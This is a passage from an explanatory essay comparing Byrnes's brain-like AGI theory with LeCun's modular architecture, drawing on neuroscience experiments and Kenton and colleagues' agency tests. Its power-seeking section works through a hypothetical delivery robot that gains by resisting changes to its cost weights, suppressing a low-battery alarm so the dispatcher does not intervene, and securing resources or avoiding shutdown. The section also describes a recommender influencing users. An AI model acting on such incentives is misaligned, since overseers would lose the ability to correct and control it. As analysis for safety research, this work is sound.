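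The same signals train both learned parts. Each assessor moves its prediction towards the signal that the Steering Subsystem actually sent, and the Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts with positive valence. When the innate circuits pass on an assessor's prediction unchanged, it becomes the target for that assessor's prediction a moment earlier, much as in actor-critic learning. The cortex also learns by predicting its sensory input and correcting those predictions against the input it actually receives.

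| Part | Brain regions in Byrnes's account | Content | Closest parts of LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Generator | Cortex | Learned | World model and actor |
| Thought Assessors | Mainly the striatum, with part of the amygdala | Learned | Critic |
| Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Innate | Intrinsic cost |

The two designs are more alike in function than in anatomy. LeCun compared his hard-wired cost to the basal ganglia and amygdala, most of which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem. If Byrnes is right, an engineer who copied those regions as a fixed cost would make part of the critic unable to learn. Byrnes's loop also has no separate configurator. The circuits that evaluate other thoughts also evaluate the thought of switching tasks.

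### How innate circuits respond to learned ideas

The brain needs a scorecard because its innate circuits can't read learned concepts. Adam Marblestone, who explains the theory in Asterisk, gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame comes largely from innate circuitry, but no innate circuit could contain the concept of a scientist or the location of the neurons that would later represent one.

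An assessor solves this by learning to predict the innate response from the inputs of many cortical neurons. Inputs that don't help with the prediction lose their influence. After enough embarrassing occasions, the neurons that represent an admired colleague contribute to a prediction of shame. The innate circuits still contain no concept of a colleague, but they receive a number in a fixed position on the scorecard, and evolution has already determined how they respond to it.

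Laughter may develop in the same way. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A baby who laughs at peekaboo later laughs at jokes and awkward moments too, because the laughter assessor has learned to predict the same innate response from more abstract thoughts.

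The delivery robot could use this method to score a simulated low battery. Its engineers would train a predictor on later voltmeter readings, and it would learn which features of a simulated state go with a flat battery. The fixed hunger term would then use the predicted reading as its input. The engineers would only have to define the voltmeter signal, which they can do before training. The predictor could still be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, in which case the hunger term would work as designed but respond to an incorrect reading.

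### From a slice of cake to a plan

Byrnes's main worked example is his desire for prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. As he raised his first forkful two years earlier, his assessors predicted a mildly pleasant taste. The taste signals went to his cortex and also to his medulla, where innate circuits took his physical state into account and produced a much stronger response, with salivation, hormones and high valence. The assessors' predictions had been too low, so the Steering Subsystem sent corrections. His concept of himself eating this cake was among the cortical signals active at that moment, so from then on it raised the predicted valence of any thought that contained it.

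Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. It transfers information from an innate taste circuit to a concept that evolution could not have anticipated.

Planning then follows from small differences in valence. An idle thought about the cake has slightly positive valence. Thinking of a possible way to get a slice has a higher valence, firmly deciding to get one has a higher valence still, and bringing a forkful to the mouth has the highest. The assessors learned early in life that thoughts later in this series tend to occur closer to the moment of eating the cake. Each mental step towards the cake therefore raises the valence and tends to last, while a step back lowers it. Byrnes eventually drops hints to his family before his birthday or phones a bakery, although he has no innate drive to phone bakeries.

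The other assessors' predictions can count against ordering the cake. If he feels sick when he picks up the phone, his assessors weakly predict that the call will lead to eating, and his innate circuits respond to that prediction with negative valence. He may order the cake anyway because the predicted valence is strong enough. He may also think of himself as a person who plans sensibly, a different thought with a different scorecard.

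This is the least developed part of the account, and Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of it. One reader objected that vividly imagining the cake probably activates the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine to get money for the ingredients does, even though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes answered that people can tell workable plans from fantasies, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, though he doesn't say what it is. He added that the assessors would learn to use this signal.

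*social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that the example involves planning with a world model. It suggests that Byrnes has a socially learned association between thinking about food and ordering it. That could well be enough to explain a call to a familiar bakery. Kenton and colleagues' test would help distinguish the two explanations. If the bakery announced that it had stopped making the cake, a planner would immediately try something else, whereas a simple association would probably make him keep phoning for a while.

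### Rats that suddenly want salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting. Their rats had never been deprived of salt. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the cage wall with a sound. Eight seconds later, it withdrew and a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dislike the lever, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave the rats injections that induced severe salt deprivation and brought out the lever again, without the salt water. The rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

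A system that learned only the average past outcome of the lever would have kept avoiding it, because every outcome had been bad. Robinson and Berridge conclude that cravings do not come only from accumulated pleasant memories. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the assessors predict the same salty taste before and after the injection, but the innate circuits respond differently to that prediction once the body lacks sodium.

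For example, suppose the learned guess G for approaching the lever is −0.8, and in a salt-deprived rat the innate calculation I is 1 and the override weight w is 0.7. The actual valence is then 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.46, so the rat approaches. Before the injection, G and I are both negative, so the valence is negative for any value of w.

Other experiments have produced similar results. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes studies in which rats tasted a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they sought out the same liquid even though it no longer contained salt, and even if they had never tasted salt in that state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) recorded dopamine neurons in rats. In normal rats, salty water reduced the neurons' activity below baseline. After sodium depletion, it caused larger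 peaks than sugar had in earlier tests. The study measured the response to salt on the tongue, so it supports the idea that evaluation depends on the body's state but provides less evidence about learned predictions.

LeCun's design could also account for the salt result. His planner would simulate the taste, and a hard-wired cost that took sodium levels into account would score it as good. An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine is harder to explain with such a planner. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters later made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and the chain. The rats then pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. A planner that applied a fixed thirst drive to every simulated future would have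 preferred the lever even without that experience.

Byrnes thinks the delay is the most likely reason for the difference. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade when the outcome is more than a few seconds or steps away, whereas predictions of valence extend much further. In the salt experiment, the taste followed the lever immediately, but for sugar water the rats had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In Balleine's first study, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry pressed it just as eagerly when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap afterwards. Similarly, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he went to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls.

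If Byrnes is right about the delay, the scorecard gives a rat's innate circuits detailed information about the next few seconds but little more than a learned estimate of valence for anything later. The appeal of a distant plan would then depend mostly on what the rat has learned, even though its drives are innate. Byrnes makes a weaker claim about humans. In January 2026 he added that some human predictions of bodily reactions, such as nausea at the thought of a food, seem to extend further than the watermelon story suggests.

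Byrnes also gives an alternative explanation for the salt result. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their ordinary food probably tasted slightly salty. The valence assessor could have generalised from this experience without the innate circuits. He considers this less likely but worth checking. He thinks researchers learn more from stimulating or destroying particular neurons than from experiments of this kind.

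### Innate teachers in the brain

Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control particular social behaviours. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces his revisions, that they have been as successful with parenting and sociability as with aggression. This supports his view that kind impulses, like hostile ones, have innate sources. Asterisk gives two more recent examples. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help to make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit that combines a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Byrnes expects the same to hold for humans, but a cell group that prompts a mouse to care for its pups is far removed from a person's sense of justice.

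The distribution of cell types provides more indirect evidence. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contained a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. This would make sense if those regions contained many special-purpose circuits and the cortex contained mainly general learning machinery. The finding does not show that any of the circuits train the cortex.

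Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested such training before Byrnes wrote his series. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), they proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, that these functions differ between brain regions and change as the animal develops, and that learning takes place within an innate structure suited to the animal's problems. They argued that such a system could learn from less data. They offered these ideas as hypotheses for neuroscientists to refine and test.

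An earlier computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) illustrates how a system could learn a series of concepts from a few innate signals, without a complete innate definition of each concept. An innate detector responds when one object sets another in motion, and the system uses these events to learn what hands look like. It can then learn to judge where people are looking, on the assumption that they tend to look towards hands.

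Animals appear to use several specialised training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different part of the fly's centre for associative learning. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a remembered song from an older bird, so the reward depends on a comparison inside the brain. It also depends on context, because these signals largely disappear when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone thinks this evidence supports Byrnes's theory but says the details are far from validated. He thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

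### The dispute over learning from scratch

Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex starts out useless. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that evolution has given the mind specialised modules with innate content. Byrnes also expects disagreement from Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs. Other researchers compare the cortex at birth to a neural network that evolution has already trained. Byrnes names Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as likely supporters of his view. He says it is surprisingly hard to find out what most neuroscientists think, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

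Newborns provide the most direct test. If the cortex starts out useless, anything useful that a newborn does without learning must come from other parts of the brain. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns do it. Experiments with older babies don't settle the question either, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

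Another argument is that a genome of less than one gigabyte could hardly specify every connection between the adult cerebellum's granule cells, about 50 billion small neurons that mix incoming signals. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding wiring. If the local connections are random, later stages have to learn what the mixed signals mean. This is a good reason to expect learning in those circuits, but it does not rule out innate modules elsewhere. A short genetic rule can also produce a large, orderly pattern.

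Byrnes also argues that the fairly uniform structure of the cortex suggests one kind of algorithm learns vision, language and movement from different inputs. Other researchers have counted 180 distinguishable areas in the cortex. Byrnes attributes this variation to different settings of a similar algorithm, but a defender of innate modules could reasonably see it as specialisation.

Byrnes bases his confidence in this account mostly on how many facts about the brain and behaviour he can explain by assuming it is right. Others can't easily give this evidence much weight, because he chose both the facts and the explanations.

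The two sides may disagree less in practice than they seem to. Byrnes's definition allows the cortex to have strong innate biases, so a region that learned faces within days because evolution had prepared it to would still count as learning from scratch. The more important difference is whether a particular concept has a predictable location from birth that an innate drive can use. If it does, evolution could connect that concept directly to a reaction, without a Thought Assessor in between.

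### What a designer could use anyway

Even if Pinker is right about people, engineers usually start neural networks from random weights, so any drive they write before training has to refer to a representation that does not yet exist. Trained predictors of hard-wired signals are a reasonable solution to this problem whether or not the striatum contains them.

A designer could also replace a single critic with many separate predictors. A critic that has learned only the total future cost must relearn it when the robot's needs change. If separate predictors estimate battery charge, impacts and delay, a fixed rule can combine the same predictions differently as soon as the battery runs low. The salt experiment seems to show this flexibility, which requires only ordinary supervised learning. LeCun's critic can already include separate terms for the future values of individual drives, so his design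 would need only a modest change.

Rewards can also depend on the system's internal state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) added a drive function to a conventional reinforcement-learning agent. The function measures how far the body is from its healthy state, and it allowed the agent to model how a need for sodium changes the response to salt. In such models, the reward is usually the amount by which an action reduces that distance. If the robot's target charge is 80%, charging from 30% to 60% reduces the distance from 50 to 20 and earns a reward of 30. Charging from 80% to 100% increases the distance from 0 to 20 and earns −20, so the robot has no reason to charge past its target.

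Other parts of the account depend more on the neuroscience. If Byrnes is wrong about the brain, there is less reason to think that one general learner with a small set of fixed drives is enough for human-level ability, or that copying circuits from the hypothalamus would give a machine human social instincts. Even if he is right, engineers would have to choose which drives to include.

Engineers, unlike evolution, can inspect a trained network, find the signals that represent a concept and connect a fixed rule directly to them. Byrnes supports this kind of research but doubts that it could replace a well-designed reward. A brain-like system might have millions of learned entries and would keep changing while it ran. If in March engineers connected the delivery robot's brakes to the signals that represented a person, they would have to check in June that those signals still represented a person.

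## What makes many modules one agent

The delivery robot's modules learn from different signals, and none of them is trained to achieve the robot's overall purpose. LeCun and Byrnes both still expect such a system to act as one agent. It might do so because all the modules serve a common objective, or because a bottleneck limits the system to pursuing one thing at a time. Kenton and colleagues look instead at how the system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

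### One verdict from competing considerations

Byrnes argues that the brain has to weigh comfort, health and everything else against one another and reach a single answer, because a person can't sit on the couch and go to the gym at the same time. He was replying to a reader who suggested that people have separate value systems from different periods of evolution, such as an old one that rewards sugar and a newer one that rewards social status. A single overall reward signal is one way to settle conflicts between these systems, and Byrnes said he had heard of no other that made sense to him.

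Byrnes speculates on theoretical grounds that even a bacterium needs something similar. Some bacteria swim straight for a while and then tumble into a random new direction, and they tumble less often when conditions are improving. If both food and a toxin lie ahead, the cell still has only one tumbling rate, so it has to combine its measurements of the two into something like a single score.

A system with a single score can still divide its time between several pursuits. Byrnes's example is a reward equal to log(eating) + log(social status), in which each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Suppose the delivery robot has eight hours, spends x of them on deliveries and the rest on inspecting fire doors, and receives this reward:

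R = 3 log x + log(8 − x)

The reward is highest when 3/x = 1/(8 − x), which gives six hours of deliveries and two of inspections. If the reward were 3x + (8 − x), the robot would spend all eight hours on deliveries. So an observer who sees a system switch between pursuits can't conclude that it contains several agents.

Inner conflict is a harder case. People on hunger strike, for example, may feel that their hunger is an outside urge and that their wish for freedom comes from their real self. Byrnes thinks both come ultimately from innate drives, rather than the hunger coming from the Steering Subsystem and the wish for freedom from the Learning Subsystem. In his explanation, thinking about oneself tends to bring to mind how one looks to other people, which triggers social drives such as pride. Plans to bind one's own future behaviour require thinking about oneself, so they mostly serve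 pride rather than hunger. He also points to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by planning with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would not develop aims of its own.

Byrnes compares the two subsystems to gears in one machine and denies that either is an agent by itself. The Learning Subsystem can sustain a thought only if the Steering Subsystem responds favourably, and the Steering Subsystem does not understand the world or make plans. He imagines a person who thinks of having surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem. If the Steering Subsystem responds favourably to the thought, the person goes ahead. The Learning Subsystem has not bypassed the Steering Subsystem, because the Steering Subsystem responded by its usual rules.

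His argument shows that a system with one body needs some way of settling conflicts, but it doesn't have to use a single score. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT from layers of simple behaviours that could suppress one another, with no central calculation of what was best overall. The delivery robot could likewise follow fixed priorities, with the bumper switch always overriding the planner.

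A common objective is also not enough to make several modules one agent. Two delivery robots may have identical cost functions and still get in each other's way in a corridor, because each plans only its own movements. If a single planner chose the movements of both, they would be closer to one agent with two bodies.

### One complex task at a time

LeCun's agent can plan only one complex task at a time, and he speculates that a similar limit in people is related to consciousness. He suggests that if the brain were large enough to hold many independent world models, it might not need a configurator, and the "illusion of consciousness" would disappear.

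Byrnes attributes the limit to the way thoughts spread across the cortex. Small patches of cortex can briefly hold weak activity for several possibilities, but he expects one pattern to spread and displace the others within roughly a tenth of a second. He cites a 2007 study by Adam Johnson and David Redish, who recorded from the hippocampus of rats in a maze. At a fork, the rats' neurons represented one path and then the other.

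Cognitive architectures, computer models of the whole mind, have a comparable bottleneck. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, can propose several next steps at once but selects one in each decision cycle. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives each module a small buffer and applies one rule at a time to the buffers' contents. Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom later proposed the Common Model of Cognition, based on similarities among Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma (*Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition*, 2021).

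The Common Model has modules for perception and movement, a working memory for whatever is currently active, a declarative memory for knowledge and a procedural memory for skills. The procedural memory evaluates possible actions and controls the flow of information. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), most interactions between the other modules go through working memory. All the modules work in parallel, but behaviour is sequential, with one decision about every 50 milliseconds in people.

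In the Common Model, planning results from a long series of these cycles, each of which does very little, rather than from a separate planning module.

### Testing the Common Model on brain scans

In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested whether the brain is organised in this way. They used functional MRI scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain data. The participants had performed seven tasks covering a broad range of mental abilities.

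The researchers first matched each component of the model to a brain region. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease that uses the same model, gives the usual assignments:

| Component | Brain region |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Long-term (declarative) memory | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
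| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia |
| Perception | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
| Action | Motor cortex |

Stocco and colleagues then translated the links between the Common Model's components into predictions about which brain regions influence which others. They fitted these predictions to the scans with dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method for estimating such influences, and compared the fit with that of six alternative layouts from neuroscience, three hierarchies and three hub-and-spoke designs. The Common Model fitted far better than all six, in each of the seven tasks and across all of them together.

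The margin was large, but the method can only rank the candidates that the researchers chose, and three of the co-authors had proposed the Common Model themselves. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, reduced the dependence on chosen candidates by inferring a network from the same kind of data without starting from the model. The network shared many of the model's connections. Sibert, Stocco and Hake (2021), in *The structured mind at rest*, reported that the Common Model also gave the best account of brain activity in people who were not doing any task.

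These results support the idea that the brain has a stable division of labour with a well-connected working memory. They are weaker evidence for a strict bottleneck, since three of the losing layouts were built around a hub. They also have little bearing on whether the brain pursues a single objective, because the scans measure how regions influence one another and none of the five components tested corresponds to the hypothalamus or to LeCun's intrinsic cost.

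A bottleneck makes a system do things one at a time, but it doesn't by itself give the modules a common goal. An office printer, for example, handles one document at a time for twenty departments that may have different goals. A system can also be one agent without a strict bottleneck. LeCun allows several policy modules to act at once, and a robot could have one world model for its wheels and another for its arm. The robot would still be a single agent if one cost function ranked the combined plans.

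The bottleneck does, however, require a rule for deciding which routine gets the only world model next when delivery and charging both need it. If the routines simply take turns, the robot may behave like two services that share equipment. If the rule instead gives the world model to whichever request will reduce the total cost most, the same objective also guides what the robot thinks about.

### Changing what actions lead to

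In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues start with a diagram of causes and effects, and pair each variable with a second one that represents the rule for how it responds to its causes. For the mouse on the icy floor, one rule gives the chance of slipping and another gives the location of the cheese. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and records whether the mouse's decision rule adapts while the others stay fixed. This test does not depend on finding an objective or a bottleneck in the system's diagram.

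Two further checks identify decisions and objectives. A decision rule adapts because of what the decision brings about, so it stops adapting when the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects. An objective matters for its own sake, so the system still adapts to changes in it after the experimenter removes its effects. The mouse's position fails this second check. If finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the floor is, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. The procedure then groups each decision with the objectives that directly shape it and counts each connected group as one agent.

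Kenton and colleagues apply this to an actor-critic system that makes a single choice. The critic produces a score Q for each possible action, equal to the reward it expects. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S, and the state determines the reward R. The two parts have different objectives:

Actor: Y = Q(A)

Critic: W = −(R − Y)²

The actor does best by choosing the action the critic scores highest, whatever its real consequences, while the critic does best when that score matches the reward that follows.

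Suppose the delivery robot's critic gives the left corridor a score of 0.8 and the right corridor 0.4. The actor goes left, so Y is 0.8. The reward is 0.6, so W is −(0.6 − 0.8)², or −0.04. Builders then close the left corridor. If an experimenter holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor keeps going left, because its objective depends only on those scores. If the critic can relearn, it lowers the score for the left corridor, and the actor goes right.

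The procedure therefore finds that the critic responds to changes in how actions affect the state, and that the actor responds to those changes only through the critic. It classifies the system as two agents with separate objectives.

Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram that leaves out some variables and shows a single agent. They consider both diagrams accurate, with the coarser one just less detailed. More generally, they hold that whether a variable counts as a decision or an objective depends on which other variables are in the model. For example, if the model omits the real objective, the procedure labels the variables that lead to it as objectives. The level of detail may even determine whether the procedure finds an agent at all. The number of agents in the robot therefore depends on the chosen level of description.

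The choice of diagram matters for safety. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed to an apparently reasonable diagram in which the critic is the only agent. Under the usual analysis, the system in that diagram is not trying to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's scores to the critic's objective. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, since the system clearly does try to influence both. The coarse diagram shows this incentive, but the detailed diagram with two agents would need a new concept of joint incentives, which they leave for others to develop.

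A critic whose only objective is accurate forecasting and an actor that only picks the highest number together steer the world towards high reward. Someone inspecting each part separately would not find that goal in either. This result is one of the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a system made of bounded parts is itself bounded.

The procedure can also merge separate agents. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot share the same objective, but the robot has to infer the person's preferences from what the person does. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. They suggest that a future version might separate the two by adding a condition on what each decision-maker remembers. LeCun's modules use the same state estimate and memory, and one planner evaluates each sequence of actions as a whole, so they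 are not separate in the way the person and robot are.

Applying the test to a real robot would be laborious, because an experimenter would need a way to alter every relevant rule and would have to wait for the system to retrain. Kenton and colleagues expect the test to be easiest to apply in software simulations, where experiments take fewer resources. The test is guaranteed to find the right agents only if every agent responds optimally to each change in the rules.

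### The mind as a society

*The Society of Mind* (1986), by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, is the best-known account of a mind without a single agent in charge. It describes the mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of which is intelligent on its own. Minsky calls these processes agents, although many are too simple to select actions for their expected effects.

In his main example, a child is playing with blocks. Builder stacks them, Wrecker knocks them down, and both belong to a larger process called Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict for long, Play weakens relative to its rivals, and the child goes off to eat. No process compares the value of a tower with the value of a meal.

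Later writers have used similar models to explain indecision and procrastination. Kaj Sotala's essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, which began in 2019, draws partly on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a client's conflicting impulses as parts with their own concerns.

Some evidence from the brain supports this picture. Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* describes how jawless fish called lampreys choose between actions. In the lamprey's equivalent of the cortex, separate regions for actions such as tracking prey, fleeing and holding on to a rock each have their own loop through the striatum. The striatum blocks every action by default and releases one when the signal for it becomes strong enough. Byrnes accepts this kind of competition in his own account. But the striatum can release the action with the strongest signal only if the signals are comparable,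 so even the lamprey may have something close to a common scale.

A defender of Minsky can accept that the body does one thing at a time and still deny that its successive choices come from one ranking. Suppose three modules in the delivery robot vote on whether to deliver, recharge or wait:

| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Deliver | Recharge | Wait |
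| Battery | Recharge | Wait | Deliver |
| Collision avoidance | Wait | Deliver | Recharge |

When the robot's three modules vote on pairs of actions, delivering beats recharging, recharging beats waiting, and waiting beats delivering, each by two votes to one. The robot as a whole therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each module does. No cost function can reproduce these results, because it would have to assign a lower value to delivering than to recharging, to recharging than to waiting, and to waiting than to delivering.

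The usual objection is that such a system wastes resources. If the robot loses 0.05 each time it changes plan, it can make three changes, return to its original plan, and end up 0.15 worse off. But a group of modules can avoid this loss without having a single objective. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) describes committees in which every member has a veto. If the delivery and battery modules each have one, the delivery module can block a switch from delivering to recharging, and the battery module can block the reverse. The robot then keeps whichever plan it started with and never loses anything by cycling through plans, yet no strict ranking of the two plans explains both cases.

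This seems to be the best argument for treating a modular system as more than one agent. Its weakness is that a committee whose members have vetoes misses trades that would benefit all of them. Suppose the robot is recharging on Monday, and switching to delivery would leave the delivery module 1.0 better off and the battery module 0.2 worse off. On Tuesday it is delivering, and switching to recharging would leave the battery module 1.0 better off and the delivery module 0.2 worse off. With vetoes, neither switch happens. If the modules agree in advance that the one with more at stake decides, each gains 1.0 on one day and loses 0.2 on the other, for a net gain of 0.8.

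Letting the larger stake win minimises the sum of the two costs. Economists have a more general result for groups that can mix their options, for example by choosing between them at random. If no alternative to a compromise would be better for every member, that compromise minimises some weighted sum of the members' costs. Modules that bargained well would therefore arrive at weights much like LeCun's, even if nobody had built them in. Training that penalises waste would probably push in the same direction, so a society of modules may become more like a single agent as it becomes more capable. How far this goes would depend on whether training gives the modules a way to trade across days, which a system with little memory may lack.

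### When the weights change

The hard-wired drives in LeCun's architecture never change, but the configurator can change their weights. In the earlier calculation, when the hunger weight u was 1, the robot delivered first because that plan cost 3.6 and recharging first cost 3.7. When u was 2, it recharged first because that plan cost 4.4 and delivering first cost 5.7. Suppose u alternates between these values before the robot has made progress on either plan, and each change of plan adds a cost of 0.05 because the robot has to turn round.

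| | u | Cheaper plan | Advantage over the other plan | Total spent on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Deliver first | 0.1 | 0 |
| Configurator raises u | 2 | Recharge first | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Configurator lowers u | 1 | Deliver first | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Both changes are worthwhile under the weights in force when the robot makes them, since the gains of 1.3 and 0.1 each exceed the switching penalty of 0.05. But after the full cycle, the robot is back to its first plan and 0.10 worse off, and after ten cycles it would be 1.0 worse off. If the penalty were more than 0.10, the robot would continue recharging when u fell back to 1, and the cycle would stop.

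Someone who thinks LeCun's robot is a single agent can reply that the weights may depend on the state. For example, the configurator might follow a fixed rule that sets u to 1 while hunger is below 0.6 and to 2 once it reaches 0.6. The total cost is then

C(s) = Σ uᵢ(s) ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ(s) TCⱼ(s)

Once training has fixed the learned terms, the right-hand side depends only on the state, so it is still one fixed function, though a more complicated one. The weights change only when the state changes, and a different plan may be better in the new state. This doesn't make the system a different agent, just as someone who prefers soup in winter and salad in summer is the same person all year.

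The reply works only if the planner scores each predicted state with that state's own weight. Delivering first takes hunger through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the rule above, the hunger cost is 0.5 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.7, and the undelivered parcel adds 1.5, for a total of 5.2. Recharging first keeps hunger below 0.6 and still has a total cost of 3.7, so the robot should recharge. If the planner applied the present weight of 1 to every step, the total for delivering first would be 3.6, and the robot would deliver first. It would then reach states where the hunger cost is twice what the planner had predicted. LeCun's description of planning does not specify which method the cost module uses.

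The definition of "state" also needs a limit. If the state can include the dispatcher's latest instruction, the time of day and everything in memory, then almost any behaviour minimises some function of it, even that of a robot that obeys a different person every hour. The reply is meaningful only if the designers fix in advance both the rule for setting the weights and the facts that rule can use.

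If a dispatcher changes the weights in its cost at will, the robot has no single fixed cost over its working life. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a system makes two decisions at different times, and their procedure assigns both to the same agent because both serve the same objective. By that reasoning, a robot that minimises one cost in the morning and another in the afternoon could count as two successive agents. The dispatcher's preferences might then explain the robot's behaviour over a month better than any cost inside it.

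LeCun's recent descriptions are compatible with this arrangement. In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) describes the long-term aim as an integrated, modular architecture that searches for actions to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails. If each task comes from outside, mainly the world model and the guardrails persist from one task to the next.

A trained configurator makes the robot harder to classify. If training rewards the configurator for keeping the intrinsic cost low over a whole month, it might raise u every evening, because the chargers are free at night, and lower u every morning. The cost that the planner minimises would then change twice a day, but both changes would help keep the monthly total low. The robot may therefore still be a single agent, with an objective that comes from the configurator's training and appears in none of the cost terms. LeCun did not specify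 how the configurator is trained, so the design does not determine whether the robot is a single agent.

### Consequences for power-seeking

An agent with one fixed cost function has a lasting reason to acquire things that help it pursue its objective. For a robot, a second charger or a key to every door will still serve the same objective next month, so the robot can recover the resources it uses to get them. It also has a reason to resist changes to its cost function, because with a different function it would choose plans that score badly on the current one.

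State-dependent weights can also reward a planner for changing the robot's mode. If u drops to 0 whenever the robot is in maintenance mode, the predicted cost of delivering first falls from 3.6 to 1.5 in that mode, even though the battery is just as flat. A planner that scores future states by their own weights would therefore have an incentive to put the robot in maintenance mode.

Outside control of the weights makes long-term plans less likely to succeed. A robot that works today on a plan for next month may have different weights by then and abandon it. But a fuller battery lowers the hunger cost whenever u is positive, so changing the weights does not remove the usual instrumental reasons to gain energy and keep running.

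A planner may also have an incentive to prevent the change itself. Suppose u is 1 and the world model predicts that the dispatcher is about to raise it to 2. The robot would then switch to the recharging plan, at a cost of 3.75 by its present weights, including the change of plan, instead of 3.6. Preventing the change is therefore worth up to 0.15. If u is 2 and about to fall to 1, preventing the change is worth 5.75 − 4.4, or 1.35. These incentives arise only if the world model can predict the dispatcher's behaviour and the planner evaluates future outcomes with its present weights.

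Two of Kenton and colleagues' examples suggest that capable systems would adapt to the people who direct them. In the first, a person can override a learning system's actions, and the system generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how the overrides work. In the second, a content recommender maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If that model is built from data on past users, the recommender's choices depend on how recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as influencing people in a goal-directed way. In the delivery robot, the equivalent might be a low-battery alarm that prompts the dispatcher to raise u. With u at 1, a planner that had learned this connection would have a reason to keep the alarm from sounding until it had delivered the parcel.

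If the configurator is trained, the lasting incentives would come from whatever objective its training produced. A configurator that had learned to keep costs low over a month would have the same reasons to secure chargers and avoid shutdown as an agent with a fixed cost. It could act on them by adjusting the weights, and the dispatcher would notice only that the robot gave charging unusually high priority in the evenings.

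## What modular agents built so far have shown

Researchers have built several systems in which a perception module, a world model and an actor work towards one objective. Most play games or control simulated robots. All leave out parts of LeCun's design, usually the hard-wired drives and the configurator, so they mainly test whether the remaining parts can work together. They have an advantage over the brain as evidence because their designers have published what each system optimises.

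### Dreamer learns from imagined experience

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program developed at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025. DreamerV3 trains three neural networks at the same time on stored experience: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses the program's observations and predicts the next compressed state, the reward and whether the episode will continue.

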